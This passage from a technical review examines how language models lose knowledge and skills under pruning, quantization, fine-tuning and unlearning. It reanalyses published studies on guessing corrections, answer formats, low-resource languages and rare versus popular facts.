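For Llama under Wanda, the gap between MMLU and GSM8K shrinks from 41 points to 18. Under 2:4 pruning, the gap disappears or slightly reverses, although the model has lost nearly everything on both tests. The gap is still wide for the distilled model, so guessing can't explain the whole pattern.

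The correction also lowers some of the reasoning scores. GPQA-Diamond, one of *UniComp*'s three reasoning tests, consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Pruning with Wanda reduced Llama's accuracy on it from 33% to 23%, slightly worse than guessing, but this counts as keeping 70% of the original ability in the uncorrected average. On the other two tests, which require written answers, Llama kept 25%.

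Across the six knowledge tests, correcting for guessing lowers the average from 84% to 74%, still far above the reasoning tests. But several of these tests have little to do with recalling facts. Llama kept the most on WinoGrande, which involves working out what an ambiguous word refers to, and PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks. It lost the most on the academic questions in MMLU. So the averages don't show that factual recall is especially robust.

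Correcting for guessing also changes the results for instruction following. In all four versions of Llama that von Rad and colleagues pruned, instruction following held up better than the above-chance part of the MMLU score. The same was true in two of the four Qwen versions. This comparison is rough because the instruction test has only 300 prompts and a model may satisfy some instructions by accident.

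Chance correction assumes that a model with no remaining ability will guess evenly among the options, but damaged models sometimes score below chance. Wang and Bagci cite 2-bit models that scored between 2% and 9% on MMLU, probably because they often failed to give a valid option.

### Rankings that change on a fair comparison

Wang and Bagci looked for these problems in 20 published studies of damaged models. They could recompute 13 rankings of which tasks were most fragile. In nine of these, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after Wang and Bagci corrected for guessing or compared tasks that required the same kind of answer. The 20 studies didn't include *UniComp* or the work by Jin and colleagues.

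Li and colleagues rounded models to 3 bits and found more damage on GSM8K than on MMLU. After the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 42% on GSM8K and 38% on MMLU, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 14% and 10%. The difference was larger in the 13-billion-parameter model, which lost 34% and 17%.

The clearest reversal comes from Du and colleagues, who gave a Mistral model longer prompts. Its accuracy fell by 34 points on GSM8K and 20 on MMLU, but the corrected losses were 48% and 70%. However, this study did not change the model's weights. Of the other three reversals that Wang and Bagci describe in detail, two come from hardware faults and only one from compression, in which Men and colleagues removed layers.

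Two rankings, both about reasoning, held up when the comparison used one format. Gromov and colleagues removed a fifth of a model's layers and saw its GSM8K accuracy fall from 50% to 11%, while its MMLU accuracy held steady even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. Liu and colleagues found that quantization hurt performance on harder mathematics problems before easier ones. The audit removes much of the evidence for a general ranking, but some good evidence remains that problems with several steps are fragile.

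Wang and Bagci read some values off published graphs, with errors of up to three points. The corrected results also supported their own theory, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit.

### What the model has to write

Correcting for guesses doesn't remove the difference between recognizing an answer and producing one. To measure that difference, Wang and Bagci asked the questions in each of their 16 tasks in four ways. The model had to choose the answer from a list, write it alone, put it in JSON (a structured data format), or write it twice, separated by a comma.

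Under random damage, the fragility exponent $n$ was typically 1.5 times as large for writing the answer alone as for choosing, 2.5 times as large for JSON, and about 8 times as large for writing the answer twice. According to the rank-one model, damage that leaves 80% of the ability to choose leaves $0.8^{1.5}$, or 72%, of the ability to write the answer alone, compared with 57% for JSON and 17% for writing it twice. The pattern was similar under compression.

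Many failures on the stricter formats had little to do with knowledge. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format broke the required template, and 79% of those responses still contained the correct answer. When the model failed in this format, it could give the correct answer on its own 69% of the time.

The same problem appeared in function calling, where a model writes a command for another program. Format failures made up 68% of the errors caused by damaging the model, and 77% of those failures had the right function and inputs. A program might still reject such a command, but the error doesn't mean that the model has forgotten which command to use.

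Wang and Bagci found that the exponent for writing the answer twice was about 8 times the exponent for choosing an answer, but this fell to 1.9 times when they counted any response containing the correct answer as correct. With the same scoring, the exponent for writing the answer alone was still 1.45 times the exponent for choosing. This remaining advantage for choosing depends partly on how they corrected for guesses. When they assumed that guessing never helped with written answers, choosing was more robust in only five of the eight models, and their preregistered test required seven.

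It is still unclear why writing an answer twice is so fragile. JSON should have failed first, since it has more symbols to get right. Four preregistered explanations based on the intact model's confidence did not account for the difference.

The answer format changed how early tasks failed but had little effect on the order in which they failed. In a typical model under one kind of damage, the sum of a task effect and a format effect explained 89% of the variation in log fragility. Comparing knowledge and reasoning in the same format should therefore give a meaningful ranking. *UniComp* can't provide one because it mostly tests them in different formats.

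### Longer problems and longer answers

A problem's length matters even when its format stays the same. Wang and Bagci asked models to add two, three or four two-digit numbers. Each extra number made the task more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage they compared.

As with long memorized passages, small chances of error may add up. If a damaged model has a 90% chance of getting each addition right, it will correctly add four numbers, which takes three additions, only 73% of the time. Models may not add numbers one at a time, but any method that needs several correct steps has the same weakness.

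Fragility is harder to predict for tasks that require long answers. Wang and Bagci tested mathematics with written reasoning, computer code, instruction following and function calling in four models. They ranked each task's fragility among all the model's tasks, once under random noise and once under Wanda pruning. The two ranks were within 25 percentile points of each other in only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model. They had preregistered a prediction of at least 12.

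Mathematics with written reasoning became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. The calibration text may be responsible here too, because it was ordinary web text. Instruction following stayed among the most robust quarter of tasks in every model. This seems to conflict with *UniComp*, but *UniComp* used a different instruction test, which was so hard that the intact Llama passed only 28% of it.

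Some kinds of factual recall also fail sooner than others. National capitals were among the most robust tasks in every model that Wang and Bagci tested, while MMLU questions on subjects such as history and nutrition were more fragile than the average task. The intact models had much larger answer margins on the capitals. A study that compares capitals with adding four numbers could easily find that facts outlast skills, and one that compares obscure trivia with copying from a passage could find the reverse. Neither result would apply to all facts or all skills.

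### Languages with little training text

Researchers can compare a well-practised skill with a poorly practised one by testing a model on the same task in different languages. Training data usually contains far less text in Bengali or Zulu than in French. If poorly practised skills fail first, compression should do more damage in Bengali and Zulu than in French.

Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, found this pattern in an older translation model that covers 100 languages. Deleting 30% of its weights lowered the average translation score by 6.6%, but the loss was greater for languages with less training data. The loss depended more on the language the model was translating into than on the one it was translating from. Rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered the average by only 0.6%, though scores for a few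 language pairs still fell sharply.

Some translations improved after pruning, mostly in languages with a moderate amount of data. For example, the unpruned model translated an Afrikaans sentence about railway tracks as a list of vegetables, but the pruned model translated it correctly. Mohammadshahi and colleagues think pruning removed traces of badly matched sentences in the training data.

More recent language models show a similar difference between languages. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested five models on translation between English and 55 other languages. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model whose weights they rounded to about 2 bits with GGUF, the least harmful of the methods they tried. The scores come from COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

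| Language | Original score from English | Change from English | Change into English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Japanese | 85.7 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| French | 80.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Polish | 78.6 | −6.1 | −1.8 |
| Bengali | 76.1 | −16.2 | −2.3 |
| Malayalam | 57.9 | −17.3 | −2.7 |
| Zulu | 42.0 | −4.3 | −10.8 |

Marie and Fujita conclude that quality drops more in languages with lower original scores. Zulu seems to be an exception when translating from English, but the model was already so poor at writing it that its score could not fall much further. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model started with a much better Zulu score, 67.5, and lost 8.8 points, more than in any of the other five languages.

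The Bengali and Malayalam results also show that a model can lose the ability to write a language while mostly keeping the ability to read it. The Qwen model lost about 16 COMET points on writing Bengali but only 2 on translating Bengali into English. This agrees with the earlier finding about translation models, and with Wang and Bagci's finding that producing an answer is more fragile than recognizing it. However, COMET scores aren't strictly comparable between languages and can be high even for text that isn't a translation.

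Rounding to 4 bits was much safer for most of the models, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost between 4 and 11 points when translating Bengali into English, depending on the method. With GGUF it lost more at 4 bits than at 2, even though rounding to fewer bits should do more damage. Marie and Fujita ran each test only once, so small differences may not be reliable.

*UniComp* (von Rad et al.) found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training data, which seems to contradict these results, but it used multiple-choice questions and didn't correct for guessing. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, Llama kept 54% of its accuracy in the well-resourced languages and 59% in the others. Counting only accuracy above chance, it kept 21% and 14%. With this correction, the less-resourced languages lost a larger share in all eight pruning comparisons. Quantization to 4 or 8 bits still showed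 no consistent difference, perhaps because the damage was mild and the models only had to choose an answer.

Other studies of quantization also disagree. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, rounded models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to 3 bits and found that perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate harm to other languages from the family of rounding methods that includes GGUF. Model size and the number of bits may explain some of the disagreement, since small models at very low precision show the clearest losses.

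Changing the calibration text helps a little. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that calibrating with text in several languages gave a quantized Llama model its lowest average perplexity across ten languages. When Marie and Fujita used Bengali text to guide 2-bit rounding, the smaller Llama's score for translation into Bengali rose from 44.9 to 48.0, still far below the original 75.6.

Thomas instead repaired models after quantization by training a small correction for each language. In languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, this reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in perplexity but recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU. A model can therefore regain much of its ability to predict text in a language without regaining most of the answers it had lost.

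## Whether fine-tuning forgets the same items whatever it teaches

Fine-tuning always teaches a model something, whereas compression has no subject matter apart from its calibration text. The side effects of fine-tuning could therefore depend on what is taught. If fragility is a property of the item, a model should forget the same things whether it learns to translate or to summarize, but if the damage depends on what is taught, each task should produce its own pattern of losses. Testing this requires fine-tuning the same model on many different tasks and checking the same items after each one.

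### The same passages after 85 lessons

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, ran this experiment on models whose training text is public. They fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo on 85 tasks, including translation, summarization and question answering. They then measured how much each copy's log perplexity had risen on each of 141,876 passages from OLMo's original training text. The results form a matrix with a row for each task and a column for each passage.

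The simplest way to describe such a matrix is to give each task one number and each passage another, and multiply them:

$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\,\beta_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the damage that task $i$ does to passage $j$, $\alpha_i$ is how damaging the task is in general, and $\beta_j$ is how fragile the passage is. A matrix that fits this formula has rank one. Here is a hypothetical example:

| Task learned | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
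|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Summarization | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Summarization does three times as much damage as translation, but passage C is always damaged most and passage A least. In a rank-one matrix, the same passages are the most fragile whatever the model learns. Wang and Bagci's model of compression has the same form, with levels of damage in place of tasks. A higher-rank matrix adds more products of this kind, so a passage that is fragile under one group of tasks can be safe under another.

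In the OLMo models, a rank-one approximation explained more than half of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ above 0.5), and a rank-three approximation explained at least 69%. Chance probably explains little of the rest, because when Jin and Ren repeated some of the training with a different random seed, the damage to individual passages correlated with the original damage at 0.94.

But a good rank-one fit doesn't prove that some passages are much more fragile than others. If each task damaged all passages equally, and some tasks did more damage than others, the matrix would also have rank one. The reported fit combines differences between tasks with differences between passages, so "more than half" overstates how much the passages' fragility explains by itself.

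Which items a model forgets seems to depend more on what fine-tuning teaches in newer models. On a smaller set of 19 tasks, a rank-three approximation explained more than 88% of the variation in forgetting in two older model families, Pythia and MPT, about 75% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, and about 65% in its successor, OLMo2. Jin and Ren suggest that this is because newer models have learned a broader range of material. They tested the idea on small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees. When they taught the networks new rotations outside that range, a rank-one approximation explained more than 80% of the variation in forgetting. For new rotations within the range, it explained only about 50%, and the networks forgot less overall.

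The strength of the training also changes the pattern of forgetting. Raising OLMo's learning rate by a factor of 2.5 caused much more forgetting and increased the share explained at rank three from 75% to 96%. Severe damage may therefore affect the same passages whatever the model is taught, while under gentler training the passages affected may depend more on what is taught. LoRA is an exception, because it caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning but still gave a simple pattern, with 93% explained at rank three.

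Two other comparisons use broader measures of ability. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent difference in forgetting between models trained on legal material and models trained on the same amount of general instructions. It attributed the forgetting to finer properties of the training data. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counted lost and gained answers separately and adjusted for guessing. It found moderate forgetting after continued training on text from one field, and low to moderate forgetting after training base models to follow instructions or solve problems. Neither comparison shows whether different kinds of training made the models lose the same items.

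### Why similarity predicted so little

If forgetting depends on what fine-tuning teaches, the passages most similar to the new task should be forgotten most, but similarity barely predicted forgetting in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Jin and Ren measured the similarity between each task and each passage in four ways, two based on the text and two on gradients. The strongest correlation with forgetting was 0.06, for the overlap between gradients.

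This seems to conflict with the unlearning experiments, in which distance from the forget set was the best single predictor of damage. One reason may be that Jin and Ren compared whole tasks with passages of up to 2,048 tokens. One fact in a passage could closely resemble something in the lesson and barely change the average similarity.

Another reason is that gradients describe only small changes to the weights. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested how large a change gradients can describe. They tracked the answer margins of 64 facts while teaching models new associations or false facts about other subjects. Before testing new runs, they nudged the weights in several directions and measured how each margin responded. By assuming that doubling a nudge would double its effect, they could closely predict the margins after other small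 nudges, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998.

Yet this method failed in five preregistered predictions of which facts the models would forget. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any for which Su and Zhang had checked the method's predictions. The formulas for coupling between facts have the same problem, because they are exact only for a small step. Two facts can have overlapping gradients at the start of training, and yet one may be forgotten and the other kept after hundreds of steps.

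The order of the training examples matters too. Su and Zhang repeated fine-tuning from the same starting point, with the same examples in different orders. For the facts on which their simplified method failed, the margins varied across these runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount. At least for single facts, some of the apparent effect of what the model was taught could therefore come from the order of the examples.

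### Forgetting caused by new facts

Fine-tuning on new facts appears to be especially harmful to a model's knowledge of old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the facts from the effect of learning to answer questions. They asked a model each question 20 times, each time after a different set of worked examples. They called a fact highly known if the model was right every time, and unknown if it was never right. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on highly known facts that were not in the training data.

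In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points and then levelled off. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. The test facts and the amount of practice with known facts were the same both times, so the unknown facts must have caused the loss.

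The loss also depended on how many new facts the model took in. Kaplan and colleagues let training change only certain parts of the network:

| Weights that training could change | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on the test facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention | 1% | 93% |
| One matrix in each MLP | 9% | 92% |
| The other MLP matrices | 24% | 88% |
| Whole MLPs | 94% | 78% |
| All weights | 95% | 78% |

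How much a model forgets depends on the content of the new facts as well as their number. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that each of many invented places was in some real country. In one version the invented names resembled real ones ("Bergadena" combines Bergamo and Pasadena), and in the other they were random codes. The model learned all the new facts in both versions. But its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million facts with realistic names, and never by more than 4 points with the codes.

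A smaller test used 10,000 facts and varied how closely the invented names resembled real ones. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the names were codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for two mixtures of codes and realistic names, and 10.3 points when all the names were realistic. The more similar the model's internal representations of the invented names and real cities were before training, the more accuracy it lost. So what fine-tuning teaches does affect how much the model forgets, and similarity can predict the loss when it is measured directly between the names in new and old facts.

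Their explanation combines this similarity with the answer margin. They treat the model's knowledge as one large lookup table, in which a new fact disturbs old facts whose subjects have similar keys. The chance of forgetting an old fact is then roughly

$$P(\text{forget}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j \rho_j^2,$$

where $m$ is the old fact's margin, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the length of the keys and $\rho_j$ is the overlap between the old fact's key and that of new fact $j$. The function $g$ falls as its input rises. This resembles the margin formula for compression, except that the size of the disturbance now differs from fact to fact.

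A lesson can therefore remove a firmly held fact before a weak one if it overlaps much more with the firmly held fact. If every lesson overlapped equally with all old facts, the margins alone would determine which facts were lost first, whatever the model learned. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a guide to which facts are more at risk, and don't expect it to give exact rates.

Teaching a model new facts doesn't have to cause this much forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalized later changes in its output probabilities relative to that copy. The model still learned nearly as many new facts, but its accuracy on the test facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15. In a more realistic test with 15,000 general instructions, accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak with the penalty and 7.4 points without it. How well a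 model retains a fact therefore depends on the training method as well as on the fact itself and what the model is being taught.

### Weakly known and rare facts

Kaplan and colleagues use only highly known facts in their main experiments, but they also report results for partly known facts, which the model got right under some sets of worked examples and wrong under others. After the same training, accuracy fell by 21 points on partly known facts, from about 64% to 43%, and by 13 points on highly known facts. In a Llama and a Qwen model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the losses were 18 to 19 points for partly known facts and 11 to 12 for highly known ones.

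The difference is larger when losses are measured as a share of what the model could answer before fine-tuning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about a third of its accuracy on partly known facts and about a seventh on highly known ones. This is good evidence that weakly held facts are also more easily lost in fine-tuning.

Some of the gap may come from the kinds of question in each group. Of the four relations tested, capitals were 51% highly known and 9% partly known, while questions about which country a place is in were 41% highly known and 44% partly known. The partly known group therefore had a larger share of questions about a place's country than the highly known group, so teaching the model about places could have harmed the partly known group more.

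For a third group of facts, the model's top answer had been wrong in all 20 trials, though it sometimes gave the right answer when it sampled less likely ones. Its accuracy on these facts was about 15% to 17% at the start of training. Fine-tuning on highly known facts alone reduced this to 4% or 5%, while fine-tuning on the mixture with unknown facts left it near 14%. The training set that best protected firmly held facts was therefore the worst for barely accessible ones. A single fragility score for each fact can't explain that result unless the effect of a training set can change sign.

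None of this establishes that the fragile facts are rare, because Kaplan and colleagues didn't count how often each fact appears in training text. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer, reporting that after OLMo2 was trained on chemistry texts, forgetting on 50,000 unrelated instruction examples rose steadily with the base model's loss on them. A low loss can mean that an example was already familiar to the base model, but it can also mean that the text is easy to predict. The paper also measured this forgetting on whole responses, after training on a single subject.

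Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested popularity directly, using the identifier codes of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. They trained a Llama model on 400 of these codes and withheld another 400. Before training, the model knew 43 of the 800. They tested it after each of 20 passes through the data, and it gave a wrong answer at least once for 24 of the 43 (56%).

In a Cox model, which estimates how different factors change the rate of an event, facts in the training set disappeared at a tenth of the rate of withheld facts (95% interval 0.03 to 0.32). Neither latent knowledge nor any of three measures of popularity had a statistically significant effect.

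Gains followed a different pattern. In the experiment with medical terms, both popularity and latent knowledge sped up learning. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of diseases linked to a term multiplied the rate of learning by 2.4. The model also learned the codes of 22 of the 379 withheld gene terms that it had got wrong before training, mostly terms for which it had latent knowledge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi conclude that prior knowledge helps a model acquire facts, while practice protects them.

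With only 43 facts at risk, however, the study could easily have missed a protective effect of popularity. The best estimate was that a one-standard-deviation increase in how often a code appeared in medical articles cut the rate of loss by two-thirds, but the interval ran from a 90% reduction to a 16% increase. The measure of latent knowledge also distinguishes poorly among facts the model already knows, since a right answer will often turn up at least once in 50 samples. And all the facts at risk were of the same kind as those taught in fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have kept them if it had been taught something else.

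In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) varied the data used in the later fine-tuning. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 facts it didn't know, until it answered all of them correctly, and then fine-tuned it on other data. The facts came from PopQA, TriviaQA, or a set of random eight-character codes paired with other random codes. The table shows the percentage that the model still answered correctly after fine-tuning on several of the later datasets.

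| Later lesson | Random codes | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LAMA (facts) | 2.1 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| EntityQuestions (facts) | 17.4 | 57.8 | 40.5 |
| WebQA (facts) | 33.8 | 72.5 | 68.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 24.4 | 19.0 | 9.4 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 27.3 | 92.4 | 87.6 |
| UltraChat (conversation) | 66.6 | 48.5 | 67.6 |

After fine-tuning on other facts, the model kept on average 13.5% of the random codes, 47.0% of the PopQA facts and 39.8% of the TriviaQA facts. After fine-tuning on mathematics, programming and conversation, it kept 38.9%, 58.4% and 57.9%, respectively. Chen and colleagues conclude that new facts cause more forgetting than other material, and that long-tail facts are the hardest to retain.

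In the table, the claim about new facts holds only on average. The model kept 87.6% of its TriviaQA facts after training on one set of mathematics problems and 9.4% after another, so the broad subject of the training data is of little use in predicting how much the model forgets. The order in which it forgets different kinds of items is also only partly stable. It usually retained the random codes worst, but after GSM8K it retained them best, a reversal that could not occur if the matrix were rank-one.

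The claim about long-tail facts is weaker. A random code is an extreme case of something the model has never seen, but it also has no meaning, and one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. PopQA contains many obscure subjects, yet after learning other facts, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model kept slightly more of its PopQA facts than of its TriviaQA facts. It kept about 83% of both, but only 15% of the random codes. Chen and colleagues had also taught the models these facts shortly before, so the results may not apply to knowledge from the original training, whether common or rare.

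The evidence is therefore stronger for weakly held facts than for rare ones. It doesn't overturn the finding that false updates in the FACTPROP graph did more harm to facts with popular answers, because none of these experiments tracked common and rare facts from a model's original training across fine-tuning on several different kinds of material.

### Suppressed facts and erased facts

All these studies measure forgetting by whether the model stops giving the right answer or by a rise in perplexity. But a model may suppress an answer while keeping the information behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured suppression and loss of information separately in small models trained on an artificial language. Its grammar has several equivalent expressions for each element, like synonyms. Once the models had learned the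 grammar, Luo and colleagues trained them further on text that used only half of the expressions.

The models soon stopped producing the missing expressions. To test whether they could still interpret them, Luo and colleagues replaced an expression in the input with a missing equivalent and compared the models' internal states. The states remained almost identical long after the missing expressions had disappeared from the output, and the models could still use those expressions to predict what came next. This ability declined only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

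The two changes have different causes. The new text contains none of the missing expressions, so the early updates consistently push their probabilities down. Steps in a consistent direction add up, and after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ the weights have moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. The later decline comes from random differences between batches of training text. Random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move the weights by a distance $D$ is therefore

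$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erase}} \propto \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

A learning rate ten times smaller should delay suppression tenfold and erasure a hundredfold. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate over a tenfold range and found that both delays scaled this way.

They saw a similar separation in a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of English-only training, but its internal states still distinguished real French sentences from scrambled ones. It recovered French immediately when they brought French back before about the hundredth step, but relearned it much less easily after that. The same happened with English and Turkish, which have less in common. In two larger models that write code, the separation appeared only in some cases.

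These experiments concern grammar and whole languages, and the later training omitted material but did not contradict it. Training on a new fact that conflicts with an old one could have a different effect. Still, a large recent model can encode a fact it fails to recall, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the losses in their experiments may be failures of recall.

Chen and colleagues offer more direct evidence about facts, but it has two possible explanations. When they mixed a tenth of the random codes into the later training that didn't teach facts, average accuracy on all the codes rose from 40.1% to 83.9%. Even if the model got every repeated code right, it must have answered about 82% of the others correctly. Chen and colleagues infer that the model had stored these codes all along but couldn't retrieve them. However, they mixed the codes in during the later training, not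 after it, so the repetition may have prevented the loss instead. Training on a few codes after accuracy had dropped, then testing the rest, would distinguish the two explanations.

Some losses may even reverse without help. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) analyses a simplified model that learns $n$ new facts at once. Early in training, its internal state for new fact $b$ changes at a rate of about

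$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\delta_b - \alpha\,\bar{\delta},$$

where $\delta_b$ is the error signal for that fact, $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal for all the new facts, and $\alpha$ is how much their inputs overlap. With 1,000 new facts and an overlap of 0.1, the shared part has 100 times the weight of the part specific to each fact. All the states therefore first shift together, and the shift reverses as the model learns the facts individually. If old facts share the same component, a model could get them wrong for a while and then recover.

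Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi recorded the first time each answer became wrong, so they would have counted such a temporary error as a loss. Temporary errors can't explain all forgetting, though, because accuracy in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments levelled off at the lower value and didn't recover.

Suppression also makes it harder to say which item breaks first. In the artificial language, the missing expressions disappeared from the output in a clear order, from the smallest units of the grammar to the largest, but the internal representations at the different levels began to fade at about the same time. If the same is true of facts, the order in which a model stops giving answers may be a poor guide to the order in which it loses the underlying knowledge.

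## Whether rare facts are easier to unlearn, and how long edits last

If models hold rare facts weakly, those facts should be easier to remove on purpose as well as by accident. Unlearning experiments can test this by using the same method to make a model forget a set of rare facts and a set of popular ones. Knowledge editing is a related test, because an edited fact is added without the repetition through which models learn ordinary facts during training.

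### Biographies repeated ten times

Real facts differ in many ways besides frequency, so Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, generated biographies of 10,000 fictitious people and trained GPT-2 models on them from scratch, the largest with 210 million parameters. Biographies of a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. The models were also trained to answer questions about half of the people, but not about anyone in this frequent group or in an infrequent group of the same size. By the end of training, they scored about 80% on questions about each of these two groups, so neither had a clear advantage before unlearning.

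Krishnan and colleagues then applied gradient ascent to the questions about one group, removing one kind of fact at a time. When they targeted employers in the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% at a similar pace for both groups. But the model could still name some employers when given the biography up to the employer's name, and its remaining accuracy was about 20 points higher for frequent people than for infrequent ones. The frequent group also kept an advantage in the larger models and under a variant of negative preference optimization.

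On the question test alone, frequency appeared to make no difference. But the unlearning had trained only on questions, so the biography test shows how far the forgetting spread to other wordings, and it spread less for frequent facts. Larger models kept even more of the biographies while losing the answers. The frequency effect disappeared only when the model was trained to reply "I don't know", which left accuracy on the biographies at 98% or more for both rare and frequent facts. This is a clear case of suppression, since the model learned a new reply and kept the facts.

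The same researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on real facts about capitals and book authors, and on mixed questions from the zsRE collection. They counted how often each subject and answer appeared close together in the model's training text. The median count for capitals was about 4,900 in the infrequent group and 1.7 million in the frequent group. For books, it was 124 in the infrequent group and about 21,000 in the frequent group.

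For the same loss of other abilities, the model forgot infrequent facts faster than frequent ones. Even when it stopped giving the right answers about frequent facts, it almost always still labeled those answers true when Krishnan and colleagues showed them to it. Every answer in this test was correct, so a model that tends to answer "true" would do well. That tendency can't fully explain the result, because scores for infrequent facts did fall.

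### Popular facts before and after fine-tuning

In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared rare and popular facts using DUET, a benchmark of 28,600 Wikidata facts that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could already recall at least approximately. Their popularity score adds the Wikipedia link counts of the subject and the answer, so it doesn't show which of the two is popular. "What is the country of Cayenne?" counts as a popular fact, probably because the answer is France.

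The main experiments used facts about cities. Borisiuk and colleagues took the least popular 5% and the most popular 5%, 482 facts each, and tried to remove one set at a time. They did this with the original pretrained model and with a copy they had first fine-tuned on all the DUET facts. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for the model's answers about the facts being removed (the forget set). ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the correct answers from 0 to 1, so lower scores mean more forgetting.

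| Llama model and forget set | Before | Gradient ascent | GradDiff | Negative preference optimization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained, rare | 0.691 | 0.476 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
| Pretrained, popular | 0.766 | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.922 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.987 | 0.350 | 0.756 | 0.428 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.935 | 0.206 | 0.220 | 0.364 |

In the pretrained model, unlearning weakened rare facts, but popular ones scored higher afterward than before. In the fine-tuned model, all three methods removed popular facts, but this damaged other facts more than removing rare ones did. Under gradient ascent, the score on other city facts fell by 0.256 when the targets were popular and by 0.058 when they were rare. Negative preference optimization gives a fairer comparison, because it lowered the scores of rare and popular targets by almost the same amount (0.559 and 0.572). The score on other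 facts still fell three times as much for popular targets, by 0.141 compared with 0.046.

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are substantially harder to erase. This fits the results for the pretrained Llama, but in the fine-tuned Llama, popular facts lost more than rare ones under every method in the table. The fine-tuned results instead support the claim that popular facts are harder to remove cleanly.

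The rise from 0.766 to 0.918 may only mean that the pretrained model started wording its answers more like the reference answers. When Borisiuk and colleagues had another language model judge the answers' accuracy, the score for popular facts fell under gradient ascent, from 0.915 to 0.804. The judge's scores still support the idea that rare facts are weaker, because accuracy fell by 37% of its original value on rare facts and by 12% on popular ones.

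The results for Gemma, a second model with 7 billion parameters, are almost the opposite of Llama's. In the pretrained Gemma, scores on popular facts fell further than scores on rare ones under all three methods. Gradient ascent lowered the popular-fact score from 0.698 to 0.032, but it also cut the score on retained facts from 0.445 to 0.110, so it damaged the model broadly. In the fine-tuned Gemma, GradDiff and negative preference optimization left scores on popular facts above 0.96 and lowered those on rare facts to about 0.3. Borisiuk and colleagues describe Gemma as following the same pattern as Llama, but that is hard to see in these numbers.

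The extra damage to retained facts from removing popular facts may not be general either. In a repeat of the experiment on the fine-tuned Llama with facts from many domains, the final scores on retained facts were about the same, between 0.73 and 0.75, whether the removed facts were popular or rare.

### Why small changes in settings matter

All of these comparisons use one learning rate, and unlearning is very sensitive to that choice. Part of the reason lies in how gradient ascent treats confident answers. If $p$ is the probability of the correct next token and $z$ is the score from which the model calculates it, then

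$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p.$$

The push against an answer is therefore proportional to $1-p$, so it is fifty times weaker for an answer with a probability of 0.99 than for one with a probability of 0.5. Facts with a high probability barely change at first, but the push grows as their probability drops, so they can go from almost untouched to gone within a narrow range of settings. In the fine-tuned Gemma, scores fell from nearly 1 to 0 over such a range.

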